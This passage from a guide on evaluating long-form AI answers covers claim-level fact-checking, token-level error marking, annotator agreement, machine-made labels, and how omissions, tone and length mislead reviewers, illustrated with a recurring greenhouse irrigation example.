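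Participants also recorded doubt. On a scale from "definitely correct" to "definitely incorrect", they rated only a little over half of the claims definitely correct. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that it is hard to be very confident in a short time. The instructions set a limit of two or three minutes for verifying each claim.

ExpertQA treats each sentence as one claim. Malaviya and colleagues considered splitting sentences further but decided against it because of the cost. An average answer had 5.8 sentences and took 13.8 minutes to check, which comes to about $3.50 at $15 an hour. ChatGPT's biographies in FActScore were about as long and contained 35 atomic facts each. At the same pace per claim, an expert would need 83 minutes to check 35 facts, at a cost of about $21 per answer. This estimate is too high because facts from one sentence often share a source, but even half of it would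 have been a heavy expense for 2,177 answers. The drawback of checking whole sentences is that one wrong word makes a long sentence count as incorrect.

The expert labels also showed that an automated FActScore was poor at finding errors outside biographies. Malaviya and colleagues measured it with F1, which combines the share of claims of a given kind that a checker finds with the share of its labels of that kind that are right. The maximum is 1. The checker scored 0.92 on true claims but only 0.12 on false ones, most of which it missed. Its overall score was still 0.84 because most of the claims were true.

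### Where claim checking stands now

Splitting answers into claims still seems worthwhile. In *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues took 100 questions with known answers and made five versions of each answer, each with more errors than the last. In one series, the date of the American Declaration of Independence moves from July 4, 1776 to August 5, then to 1781, and in the last version the colonies break away from Spain. When Llama 3.3 scored whole answers, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the correct order. When it only split the answers, and a smaller model compared each claim with the known answer, the correlation was 0.94. The test did not include searching for evidence, which is the harder half of the work.

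Models now split simple texts into claims well. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of its authors examined 410 machine-extracted claims from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, and 13 were not self-contained.

Metropolitansky and Larson found larger problems in 396 Microsoft Copilot answers on a wider range of topics. They ran four splitting methods on the same sentences with the same model and got between 7,420 and 27,717 claims, depending on the method. VeriScore, which produced the fewest claims, missed 44 percent of the checkable content. For the method that produced the most, 11 percent of the claims did not follow from the text, so a fact-checker would have judged the answers partly on claims they did not contain.

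A claim can also be faithful to the text and still lack context that matters. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, John Smith argues for government regulation while on a podcast about electric cars. If the extracted claim includes only his support for government regulation, a search may find that he opposes regulating health care, and the checker will call the claim false. They searched for evidence on each claim twice, once as extracted and once with all its context restored. When they used Google, the verdict changed for 11.5 to 13 percent of claims, depending on the extraction method. The lowest figure was for their own method, Claimify, which sets aside any sentence whose meaning remains unclear in context.

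Checking even well-split claims requires the right evidence. Zhao and colleagues compared three automated checkers on 786 facts from biographies. Three people who could use the whole internet had judged each fact, and their majority verdict was the standard.

| Checker | Where it looks | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Minutes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 70% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
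| SAFE | Google, five searches per fact | 84% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | Wikipedia, then one Google search if needed | 89% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

FActScore's automated version did worst mainly because it checked only a single page. It rejected the true statement that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because the statement came from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, and it checked Flaherty's page, which doesn't mention this, rather than the film's page, which does. More searching did not always help. SAFE's five searches often returned the same results, and Zhao and colleagues, who designed BAFE, think the extra material sometimes misled SAFE.

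Some systems save time by splitting and checking a text in a single pass, such as the model proposed in *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025). But this may not help if the evidence is poor. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting improves verdicts when each part of a claim has its own evidence, but can leave them unchanged or even make them worse when the evidence is coarse or the labels on the parts are unreliable.

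Research reports are harder to check than biographies because the evidence for one sentence may be spread over several papers. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had specialists with PhD-level training check AI-written reports on subjects the specialists had published on. The test set included 143 claims that the researchers already knew to be true or false, 120 of them with planted errors. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8 percent of these claims correctly. Only 23 of the claims were sound, so most of the specialists' 56 mistakes must have been planted errors they missed.

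The specialists did much better as auditors. A program presented its verdict with evidence, and they changed their own label only if they found the program's case stronger. After three rounds with increasingly capable programs, they labeled 90.9 percent of the claims correctly. Some of that gain may come from rechecking the same claims. Huang and colleagues found that in 22 percent of cases a specialist who had been wrong adopted a program's correct verdict, and in 3 percent a wrong verdict misled a specialist who had been right.

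SAFE running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 matched the final labels on 55.9 percent of the 621 claims in the full test set. A new checker that processes whole documents and generates follow-up questions about them reached 83.4 percent with the same model and 87.2 percent with GPT-5. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the new checker, because the specialists had revised the labels partly in response to its verdicts. Both models date from 2025, so today's checkers probably do better.

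### Why a high share of supported claims can mislead

A claim may be true even if the reviewer found no evidence for it. Min and colleagues gave such claims the same label as contradicted ones. They looked more closely at 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts and found that individual Wikipedia sentences contradicted 13 of them. Another seven were merely missing from pages where one would expect to find them. In a separate sample of 30 unsupported facts from ChatGPT about little-known people, three had support elsewhere on the web.

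The problem is worse for specialized material. In the DeepFact test, SAFE identified only 41 percent of the supported claims. Huang and colleagues report that checkers of this type often label a claim "unsupported" when a search fails.

How much a missing detail counts against a claim depends on the source. If an actor's list of films omits a title, that is some evidence that she didn't appear in it, but a data sheet that doesn't give an emitter's lifespan is hardly evidence against the claim that it lasts ten seasons. An honest report of the emitter answer would give a range, from 50 percent supported if the lifespan claim counts as false to 67 percent if it counts as true.

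True claims can also add up to a false impression. Suppose a salesman tells the grower that thousands of people water their tomatoes from a tank on the ground, and that the R2 is the best-selling emitter in the country. Both statements could be correct, and she would still conclude, wrongly, that the R2 works with such a tank. The order of claims can mislead too. "Water reached the plants. The grower added a pump" suggests that she didn't need the pump, even if the water came only after she added it. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) tests this with retellings of television episodes and books in which the individual claims are correct but the story is not. A reviewer can catch this only by rereading the whole answer after checking its parts.

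Finally, the score weights every claim equally and doesn't account for what the answer leaves out. The colour of the R2 counts as much as the pressure at which it opens. If the model had added the two sentences on nightshades and tomato varieties from its earlier answer, the reviewer would have found five more true claims, and the score would have risen from 50 to 73 percent. An "irrelevant" label catches such padding, but not true and relevant details that hardly matter. Reviewers can weight claims by importance, as rubric authors do with points, though they will then disagree about the weights. Huang and colleagues used importance earlier, to decide which claims a specialist should check.

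Greater length, by contrast, can lower the score. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of about 100 words, 94.5 percent of the facts were supported, compared with 90.5 percent at about 500 words. They attribute the drop mainly to the model running out of reliable knowledge. Shorter answers can therefore raise a model's score, and Min and colleagues recommend publishing the average number of facts and the share of refusals alongside it. Reviewers should also list the contradicted claims. The grower could then learn from the list that her emitters need half a bar of pressure, which a percentage would not show.

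## Marking the exact words that are wrong

The grower can see from a list of contradicted claims what not to believe, but anyone correcting the answer must still find the words that made each claim false. Splitting the answer into claims makes those words harder to find, because reviewers reword the text as they split it. Reviewers can instead mark the wrong words in the answer itself.

### What the marks are for

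When the wrong words are marked, an editor can replace "2 litres an hour" and leave the rest alone. Marks also let a reviewer weigh each error separately, so that a wrong flow rate counts for more than a misspelt "emitter". They are also needed to train a detector that flags probable errors while a model is still writing, because the detector has to score every token as it appears and so needs training examples with a label for every token.

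In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained detectors of this kind to spot invented names, dates and citations. The detectors use the language model's internal activity as it writes, so they need no searches and add almost nothing to the running cost. Obeso and colleagues chose names and dates over claims because a name has a clear first and last token, while a checker can't extract a claim until the sentence ends. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, their simplest detector scored an invented item higher than a genuine one 87 percent of the time. A slower method, which generates several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, did so 71 percent of the time.

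When the goal is to correct an answer, marking the exact words that are wrong may help only slightly more than marking the paragraph. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, let GPT-4o-mini retry mathematics problems it had got wrong, up to three times each. It corrected 16.9 percent of them when told only that its answer was wrong, 19.1 percent with the suspect paragraphs marked, and 19.9 percent with the suspect tokens marked. Using the reference marks instead of a detector's guesses raised this only to 20.3 percent. Token marks did help the model succeed sooner. It corrected 11.4 percent of the problems on the first retry, compared with 8.9 percent with paragraph marks.

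### From a wrong digit to token labels

A reviewer can mark the wrong flow rate in the first greenhouse answer in four steps.

1. Read the answer against the evidence. The answer gives the R2's flow as 2 litres an hour, and the data sheet gives 4.
2. Mark the smallest wrong span. Under the rubric that Min, Pang and colleagues gave their raters, this is the shortest run of text that contains the error, or, if the error is a single value, the smallest clause in which it makes sense. That is "2 litres an hour", neither the digit alone nor the whole sentence.
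3. Name the type of error and its severity. This one contradicts the source, and it is major, because the tank would run dry.
4. Map the span to tokens. Every token that overlaps the span, even by one character, gets the label 1, and every other token gets 0.

| Token | The | R2 | passes | 2 | litres | an | hour | , | so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

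The table treats each word as one token, but a model might split 2002 into "20" and "02". If a reviewer marks only the last digit, the label covers all of "02".

The third step requires deciding what counts as an error. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had people mark nearly 18,000 texts that six models had written from supplied documents or data. The annotators separated conflicts with the source from information the source didn't contain, and labelled each case evident or subtle. A statement the source didn't support counted as an error even if it might be true, but it got an extra tag so that other researchers could exclude it.

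Sometimes an error has no single smallest span. In one RAGTruth answer about preparing for an ultrasound, the marked words are "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". According to the source, 3D scans are best done between weeks 20 and 32, but the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. An editor could correct the sentence by either changing the two numbers or deleting "for the best pictures".

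Raters also need a rule for errors that follow from other errors, such as the "1 litre" and "16 days" in the greenhouse answer. The rubric that Min, Pang and colleagues used is unclear about this. Under one criterion, raters mark both an error and the later error it causes, but under another they mark the later step only if it adds an independent mistake. The greenhouse sentence would get three marks under the first and one under the second, so an organizer should choose between them before anyone starts marking.

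### How translation reviewers do it

Translation researchers have the most developed practice for marking exact errors. Their main scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), was developed in two European research projects, and its users adapt the list of error types to their needs. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators highlight the errors in each segment, usually a sentence, while they could see the whole document. The translators marked at most five errors per segment and gave each a severity and a category, such as accuracy, fluency or terminology.

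A major error adds 5 points and a minor one adds 1, so a segment with one major and two minor errors scores 7, and lower scores are better. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and found that 5 best balanced a stable ranking of the systems with a clear separation between them. Minor punctuation errors add only 0.1 points, but leaving the comma out of "Let's eat, grandma" is a major error. A segment too garbled to pick out individual errors scores 25.

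In an earlier evaluation of the same Chinese-to-English translations, crowd workers scoring from 0 to 100 had ranked a human translation last of nine. The professionals using MQM ranked it second of ten, behind another human translation. Most of the improvement in the ranking probably came from the reviewers' expertise rather than the marking, because a separate group of professionals who only scored each segment from 0 to 6 also ranked the two human translations highest.

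MQM is expensive. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed a lighter successor, ESA, in *Error Span Annotation*. Annotators mark each wrong span as major or minor, without assigning a category, and then score the whole segment from 0 to 100. ESA annotators took 34 seconds per paragraph, against 49 for MQM. The MQM experts were also paid twice as much per hour, so at these speeds a paragraph cost nearly three times as much to annotate with MQM.

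In ESA, the annotator gives the final score because adding up errors can mislead. A segment with two major errors loses 10 points, and the same segment written twice loses 20, although the translation is no worse. One mistake can also produce two marks. In one German translation, the wrong verb for "entered" also made its auxiliary wrong, and the annotator marked both. Kocmi and colleagues compared 13 English-to-German translations and found that ESA and a fresh round of MQM each ordered 94.9 percent of the pairs the same way as the official MQM evaluation.

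They also replaced parts of some translations with random words, producing sentences such as "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense". MQM annotators marked the random words 76 percent of the time, and ESA annotators only 56 percent. Yet the ESA annotators gave the damaged version a lower score in 86 percent of cases, compared with 78 percent under MQM, so they evidently often noticed the damage without marking it. Missing marks do little harm if the aim is to rank systems, but they are a serious problem for training a detector, because every unmarked token of nonsense becomes an example of correct text.

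### Measuring how far two marks overlap

Reviewers who mark spans can agree that an answer is wrong and still highlight different words. The usual measure of their agreement is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = tokens that both reviewers marked / tokens that at least one of them marked

Suppose an answer says that the maker of the R2 opened its first factory in France in 1912, but the factory was in Italy. One reviewer marks "France" and another marks "in France in 1912". Both saw the same error, but their marked spans share only one token out of four, so the IoU is 1/4, or 0.25. Counted in characters, it is 6/17, or 0.35.

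A third reviewer, who has misread the source, marks only "1912". Her overlap with the second reviewer is also one token in four. The IoU is therefore 0.25 both for the reviewer who marked only the incorrect word and for the one who marked a correct word as an error.

Published figures look better than this, at least for short texts. In RAGTruth, two annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related field marked every text, at $25 an hour, and large differences went to a third review. The two agreed on whether a text contained an error for 91.8 percent of texts, but on where the errors were for only 78.8 percent of spans. About 43 percent of the finished texts contain an error. If both annotators flagged that share, they would agree on 51 percent of texts by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.83 for agreement on whole texts.

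*When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) introduced PsiloQA, a collection of answers in 14 languages with wrong spans marked by machine. Three people with master's degrees checked 100 of the English answers, and the IoU between pairs of annotators averaged 76.8 percent. Most answers in the collection contain one wrong span, usually shorter than five words, which leaves little room for disagreement. For *ENOKI* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026), two annotators marked 100 answers from a collection whose answers average about 5,700 characters, and their character-level kappa was 0.58.

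### Why reviewers mark different words

The lowest figures come from Mu-SHROOM, Task 3 of the 2025 SemEval language-technology contests, where entrants had to find false spans in answers written in 14 languages. The official spans were the text that more than half of the annotators had marked, and the organizers scored entries by character-level IoU. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the system with the best average rank. The team also labelled the English practice set by hand to see how hard the task was. Their IoU with the official spans averaged 0.43, and the best team member reached 0.48, while their system reached 0.57.

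Huang, He and colleagues call their system's accuracy better than human, but humans also marked the official spans. The team had tuned the system's prompts automatically on official labels, so the system could have picked up those annotators' habits, an advantage the team members may not have had. They suggest that their own scores were low because they lacked the exact sources the official annotators had used and because their labelling guidelines may have differed.

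Annotators differ in what they mark. Kocmi and colleagues found that their MQM annotators marked 0.53 errors per segment, while the official annotators had marked 3.37 on the same translations. When annotators repeated the work two months later, their new marks overlapped at all with their earlier ones only about 30 percent of the time. *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), on the forerunner of Mu-SHROOM, reports that five annotators often disagreed about whether an output contained any invented content.

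Another reason is that official spans are often too wide, as Rykov, Ionov and colleagues show with examples from Mu-SHROOM and RAGTruth. For one answer about the history of collage, the official span was "5th century BC, in the form of wall paintings in Pompeii". According to the source, paper collage began in Japan in the 10th century, and there is nothing in the source about Pompeii. A system that marked "5th century BC" and "wall paintings in Pompeii" but not the harmless words between them would have found both errors and scored an IoU of only 0.70. If it had marked only the date, it would have scored 0.25.

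Spans can also be too narrow. One annotator marked only the "5", which Rykov, Ionov and colleagues treat as more precise. But changing it to "10" would give the 10th century BC, which is still wrong by nearly two thousand years.

In their RAGTruth example, a summary names the navigation app Waze as the leading cause of killings of police officers on duty. In the article, the leading cause is ambush attacks. The annotators marked the whole 118-character sentence. A system that marked just "Waze" would have found the only wrong word but scored an IoU of 0.03.

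Rykov, Ionov and colleagues therefore propose a measure that counts a system's span as correct if it lies entirely inside an official one. "France" would get full credit against "in France in 1912", but so would "1912", although it is the wrong word to mark. A span with one word too many would get no credit. The measure also favours systems that mark short spans, as theirs does. Huang, He and colleagues instead compared each entry with the single annotator whose marks came closest, which is more lenient but ignores the other annotators. An organizer could report IoU alongside twenty of the mismatched spans, so that readers can see whether the reviewers disagreed about the facts or only about where to stop highlighting.

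Labelling whole sentences avoids disagreements over where an error starts and ends, but annotators still make mistakes. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), annotators who labelled sentences were about 77 percent accurate individually after two rounds of training, and 89 percent accurate when two of them agreed. Sentence labels also don't show which tokens are wrong. *CORTEX* (2026), a study of token-level detection, used a second collection that had only sentence labels, and treated every token in an incorrect sentence as wrong. In the Waze sentence, that would label about twenty correct words as errors.

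### Labels made by machines

Marking by hand is slow, so many researchers now have models do it. For PsiloQA, GPT-4o compared each answer with a Wikipedia passage and a correct answer, and tagged the words that didn't match. Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues estimate that this cost $535 for a dataset that ended up with about 70,000 answers, or less than a cent each. They estimate that human marking of the 5,934 answers in RAGTruth's question-answering part cost roughly $3,000, or about 50 cents each.

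The $3,000 is probably too low. At $25 an hour, it pays for 120 hours. Two people marked every answer, so each would have had 36 seconds per answer. That is about enough time to read an answer of average length (119 words), but leaves almost none to compare it with the three passages it came from.

GPT-4o's marks had an IoU of 71.0 percent with the combined marks of the three people, below the 76.8 percent between the people themselves. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the combined marks included anything that any of the three had highlighted. The model was also given the correct answer, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would find errors without it.

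Obeso and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet to pick out names, dates and citations in long answers, search the web for each, and label them. One person checked a random sample of 50 labels and agreed with 84 percent, though with so small a sample the true figure could be anywhere from about 71 to 92 percent. In a second test, the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The model found 80.6 percent of them and wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of the unchanged items. At those rates, if 10 of the 100 names and dates in an answer were invented, the model would flag about 8 of them, along with about 14 genuine ones.

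A detector can learn from labels like these if its training allows for spans that are wider than the error. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong, yet every token in the span gets the same label. Obeso and colleagues first train the detector on each token's label, then gradually shift to training it on the highest score in the span. By the end, the detector has to give a high score to at least one token in an invented item and a low score to every token in a genuine one.

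Min, Pang and colleagues used four models to label solutions to mathematics problems and gave more weight to the more accurate models. Only 64 percent of the fragments the models quoted matched the solution word for word, and another model had to restore the rest. A detector with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on these labels, scored an F1 of 0.64 on wrong solutions in one test set. QwQ-32B, a much larger model that had helped to label the training data, scored 0.55.

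GPT-5 and o3 made the reference marks for that test. Human raters scored these marks 4.63 out of 5 for mathematics and science and 4.55 for code. But the raters were judging existing marks, with help from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their high ratings show that the marks looked reasonable, but are weak evidence that a person working alone would have marked the same words.

*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison between crowd workers and models. The workers, who had passed a qualifying test, marked errors in weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that models had written from data. Marking 1,000 texts cost about $500 with these workers and $3.60 with OpenAI's o3-mini. The researchers then checked samples of the marks and judged 49.5 percent of the models' marks and 45.3 percent of the workers' fully correct. The samples were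 small, and the models' sample included marks from a second task, on propaganda, so the difference means little. More importantly, over half of the marks from each source were wrong in some way, even if only in the category.

The models and the workers also marked different things. Even the models' correct marks overlapped only 24 percent with the workers' marks, or 51 percent if the error category didn't have to match. An organizer who used either source alone would probably miss many real errors. The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better. The crowd workers' results are a reason not to treat human marks as the truth in such comparisons.

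Kasner and colleagues suggest that models mark errors first and people then correct the marks. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) proposes this for ESA, and acknowledges that annotators may accept suggestions blindly. The time saved may be small when experts do the checking. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), correcting a machine's marks took 12 percent less time than starting afresh for Chinese-to-English translations, and 2 percent less for English-to-German. The second pass also improved the quality of the marks, including those people had made.

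### Errors that have no words

Omissions leave nothing to highlight, so ESA has a special tag for them. Faulty inferences are harder to place. In "The R2 opens at half a bar, so it passes 4 litres an hour", both statements are true, but the second doesn't follow from the first. Min, Pang and colleagues included invalid inferences among the errors they asked raters to mark, and a rater could reasonably choose "so", the second half or the whole sentence. Marking "so" gives a detector an example in which a harmless word is an error, while marking the second half trains it to treat a true statement about the R2 as false.

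Wrong emphasis leaves the reviewer no span to mark. An answer might describe the R2's plastic and its cap for three paragraphs and mention only in passing, near the end, that it needs half a bar of pressure. Every word would be correct, but the grower could easily miss the only fact that matters to her. The reviewer can comment on the answer as a whole, or lower the score without marking anything, as the ESA annotators did with the planted nonsense.

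## Judging relevance and finding what is missing

An answer can pass every check on its claims and wording and still be useless. Suppose the grower asks again how to keep her 60 plants watered for two weeks, and gets this:

> Tomatoes need steady moisture, and irregular watering can split the fruit. In warm weather, a plant may use a litre or more a day. Many growers water with drip emitters. The R2 passes 4 litres an hour.

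All of it is true, but she still doesn't know what to do.

### Three questions in one score

A reviewer who gives a single score for relevance may be judging whether the text addresses the request, whether each part of it helps, or whether anything necessary is missing. The answer above does not address the request. In the earlier answer, the paragraph on nightshades does not help the grower. A reviewer can test whether a passage helps by deleting it and asking whether the grower would lose anything.

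For the third, a model might tell her to fit a battery pump that delivers half a bar and to run it for 15 minutes a day. The answer addresses her request and includes nothing irrelevant, and the tank will last at 60 litres a day. But it doesn't mention a filter, and grit from the tank could block the emitters within days.

Review forms often don't separate these questions. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers check AI responses for ten types of error. One question covered both going off topic and including irrelevant information, and none covered omissions.

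In *OpenScholar* (Asai, He et al., 2024), scientists scored AI answers to 108 questions about research literature separately for relevance and coverage. GPT-4o, without a search tool, got 4.50 out of 5 for relevance and 4.06 for coverage. A small version of OpenScholar, which searches papers before answering, got 4.00 and 4.30. When the scientists compared each system's answers with answers by human experts, they preferred OpenScholar's 51 percent of the time and GPT-4o's 32 percent, even though GPT-4o had the higher average of the two scores.

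### Why omissions are harder to see than errors

A reviewer can doubt a false statement and look it up because it is on the page. She would notice that the pump answer leaves out filters only if she already knew that emitters clog.

In medicine, omissions seem to be the larger problem. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical advice from AI models, counts both recommending an inappropriate action and leaving out an appropriate one as errors. Depending on the model, potentially severe errors occurred in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which summarizes that study, reports that omissions made up more than 80 percent of the severe errors. *First, do NOHARM* also scored doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37 percent of cases. Fact-checking would not catch this problem, because an empty answer contains no false claims.

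*IatroBench* (2026) scores harmful omissions and harmful content separately, with 0 meaning no harm. The six models averaged between 0.79 and 2.28 for omissions, and none averaged more than 0.61 for harmful content. A Claude Opus model did the scoring, and a Claude Opus model also had the lowest omission score. This is a reason to distrust the ranking of the models, but a weaker reason to doubt the gap between the two kinds of harm, which appears in all six.

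Laypeople can probably help with the first two questions. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), a study of health chatbots, data workers found accuracy hard to judge but felt more confident about clarity, relevance and conciseness. But confidence is a poor guide to whether anything is missing, because someone who has never seen a clogged emitter could be quite sure that the pump answer is complete.

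### Checklists written in advance

Experts can list what a good answer must contain before they read one, so that their review doesn't depend on what occurs to them while reading. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) uses such checklists for 11 tasks in law, materials science, education, healthcare, chemistry, biology, medicine, finance and cybersecurity. Experts developed the checklists for six tasks, and the team adapted established evaluation protocols for the other five. The checklists range from 5 items, for describing a protein, to 41, for the statement of facts in a legal appeal. The checklist for summarizing a civil rights case has 26 items, such as the filing date and the remedy sought. It took about 11 hours to write, or less than seven minutes for each of the 100 cases it is used for.

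Language models do the scoring, in three steps.

1. GPT-4o extracts whatever an expert-written reference contains on each item.
2. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, does the same for the AI output.
3. GPT-4o compares the two item by item, in both directions.

Suppose the reference lists damages and an injunction as the relief the plaintiffs sought, but the output mentions only damages. Everything in the output on this item is also in the reference, so the item counts towards precision. It doesn't count towards recall, which measures omissions, because the output leaves out the injunction. The final score, F1, combines precision and recall.

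Ruan and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and early 2025. The best, Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged an F1 of 26.8 percent. The models addressed more than 67 percent of the items, but often incorrectly, so a reviewer who ticked off an item whenever its topic came up would have greatly overrated them.

The scoring is questionably strict because an item fails on precision if the output gives a correct detail that the reference lacks. The original prompts also left out the checklists. When the researchers added the whole list to the prompt for the legal statements of fact, GPT-4o's F1 rose from 6.2 to 32.5 percent, so much of the original shortfall apparently came from not specifying what the lawyers wanted. A practising lawyer would include some of those items without being asked, but the request may have needed to specify others.

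Models can also draft checklists. GPT-4o did this badly, though newer models may do better. Of the 20 items GPT-4o wrote for the civil rights summaries, the researchers judged six subjective and five unsuitable or redundant. One item was whether a legal expert had reviewed the summary, which nobody can tell from the text.

Even experts disagree about what an answer must include. For 100 computer science questions, Asai and colleagues had annotators search the web and list "must-have" and "nice-to-have" points, with supporting quotes. The annotators then saw answers from four AI systems and could revise their lists. This order let them add points they had forgotten without the answers shaping their first draft.

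For ten of the questions, two annotators each made a list, and the researchers used both lists to score the four systems' answers. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.60. It rose to 0.79 when the scores included general criteria such as length and citations, which were the same under both lists. These figures are rough because each question had only four answers. The annotators also often asked for background that the question didn't strictly require, which favoured models that pad their answers with it.

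### Measuring completeness automatically

Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, replace the checklist with a set of source texts. The score is the counterpart of the share of supported claims:

completeness = relevant facts covered / (relevant facts covered + relevant facts missing)

Two of their three methods first rate each fact's relevance from 1 to 5, where 5 means that any valid answer must include the fact and 2 means that it is on topic but doesn't help. If the grower asks whether R2s will run from her tank, the pressure at which they open would get a 5 and their colour a 2. Both methods then drop facts rated below 3.5. The third method has a language model choose which facts to keep.

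| Method | How it finds what is missing | Outputs without errors |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | Splits all the texts into statements and tests which ones the answer implies | 48% |
| Questions | Turns the texts into questions, answers them from the sources and from the answer, and compares | 66% |
| Direct | Asks a language model to list the covered and missing facts | 88% |

The last column comes from a human check of 50 examples, in which an output failed if it had even one duplicated or misclassified fact. The examples came from a collection of contradictory Wikipedia passages in which people had labelled whether each answer drew on both passages, one or neither. With these labels, the researchers could also check the methods automatically. For instance, an answer that used both passages should score 1, and one that used neither should score 0.

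The automatic check and the human check agreed 81.3 percent of the time on whether a method's output was right, which matches 122 of 150 outputs (three methods on 50 examples). This figure does not measure agreement on how complete the answers were. If both checks passed about the same share of outputs, they would agree on 56 percent by chance, giving a kappa of about 0.58.

The scores depend heavily on the method. On 500 questions from a Reddit forum, answers by the model gpt-oss-120b averaged 0.71 with the question method and 0.83 with the direct one, probably because the question method covered more facts. All three methods depend on the source texts. If none of the grower's sources mentions filters, no method will detect that the pump answer omits them, and if a source contains a mistake, an answer can lose points for leaving that mistake out.

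### How tone and length sway reviewers

A response's tone can also lead reviewers to misjudge its content. Hosking and colleagues gave language models hidden instructions to write in an assertive or a cautious style, then asked crowd workers whether each response contained factual errors. Because the instructions might change the real error rate, the researchers also carefully checked a sample themselves. The table shows the share of responses marked as having a factual error, excluding refusals.

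| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers reported the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked 300 responses in five styles. If they divided them evenly, the difference between 20.3 and 24.6 percent is only two or three errors, so it is safer to conclude that assertive responses were about as inaccurate as ordinary ones. But crowd workers caught far too few errors in every style, and they missed the most in the assertive one. In a comparison of two models based on such ratings, the more assertive model could score higher on accuracy without being more accurate.

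The workers had instructions to look up facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they had little time to do so. They earned 60 pence for each pair of responses, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes.

Greater length has a similar effect, even on experts. In a randomized trial, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, asked 458 machine learning researchers to rate reviews of conference papers. Roughly half of the raters saw an original review. The others saw a version that the team had lengthened, from an average of 268 words to 755, by repeating headings, copying the summary into other sections and adding the paper's abstract.

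The padding raised the overall score by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale. It had the largest effect on ratings of whether the review "covers all the required aspects", which rose by 0.83 points on a five-point scale, although the padding added nothing new. A reviewer looking for omissions is therefore especially likely to misjudge a long text. Senior reviewers, who oversee other reviewers, raised their overall scores by 0.39 points, compared with 0.58 for the others, but there were too few of them to show that seniority helps.

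Length doesn't explain every preference for a long answer. OpenScholar's answers, in the version that used GPT-4o, were 2.4 times as long as those by human experts. Asai and colleagues had 50 of OpenScholar's answers cut to about 333 words, close to the human average. Scientists preferred the shortened answers to the experts' or called a tie 75 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the full-length answers. The shortened answers kept much of their content, while padding the reviews had made them longer without adding any.

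None of these experiments gave experts and crowd workers the same test of tone or length. Hosking and colleagues used their own judgements as the standard, so their results can't show whether experts resist an assertive style. The closest comparison is *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), in which crowd workers agreed poorly with experts (median kappa 0.33) and gave consistently higher ratings. The study suggests that crowd workers responded more to the writer's apparent good intentions than to what the text expressed. Experts may be harder to impress in this way, but the padded reviews show that they are clearly susceptible too.

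### Keeping the judgements apart

Reviewers should read the request before the answer and note what a good answer would need. They can then go through the answer once for omissions and again for irrelevant parts, and check the facts in a separate pass.

Telling reviewers to keep the criteria separate isn't enough. Hosking and colleagues instructed their workers to read the prompt first, and explained that correct but irrelevant information should still pass on factuality. The team included some responses written for a different prompt. Workers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but also reported more factual errors in them, although the facts were no worse. An organizer can avoid this by giving a different reviewer a list of the answer's separate claims to fact-check. The list also removes most of the answer's tone.

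In the same study, workers who first checked for specific errors gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely than did the scores of people who only rated quality. An organizer who wants an independent overall impression should therefore get it from reviewers other than those who check for errors.

Asking reviewers for written reasons makes it harder for them to score on impressions. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) told raters that it would reject submissions without enough detail. To judge completeness, reviewers could quote the passage that covers each checklist item before giving a score. A reviewer rating a padded text would then end up quoting the same point twice.

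Little evidence supports such measures. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a review of randomized trials at medical journals, found only 22 of them and little sign that checklists or training improved reviewers' reports. Checklists for a particular kind of answer may work better than ones meant for any manuscript. Organizers can test their own reviewers by padding a few answers without adding content, giving the original to some reviewers and the padded copy to others, and seeing whether the padded copies score higher for completeness.

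## Judging whether a plan would work

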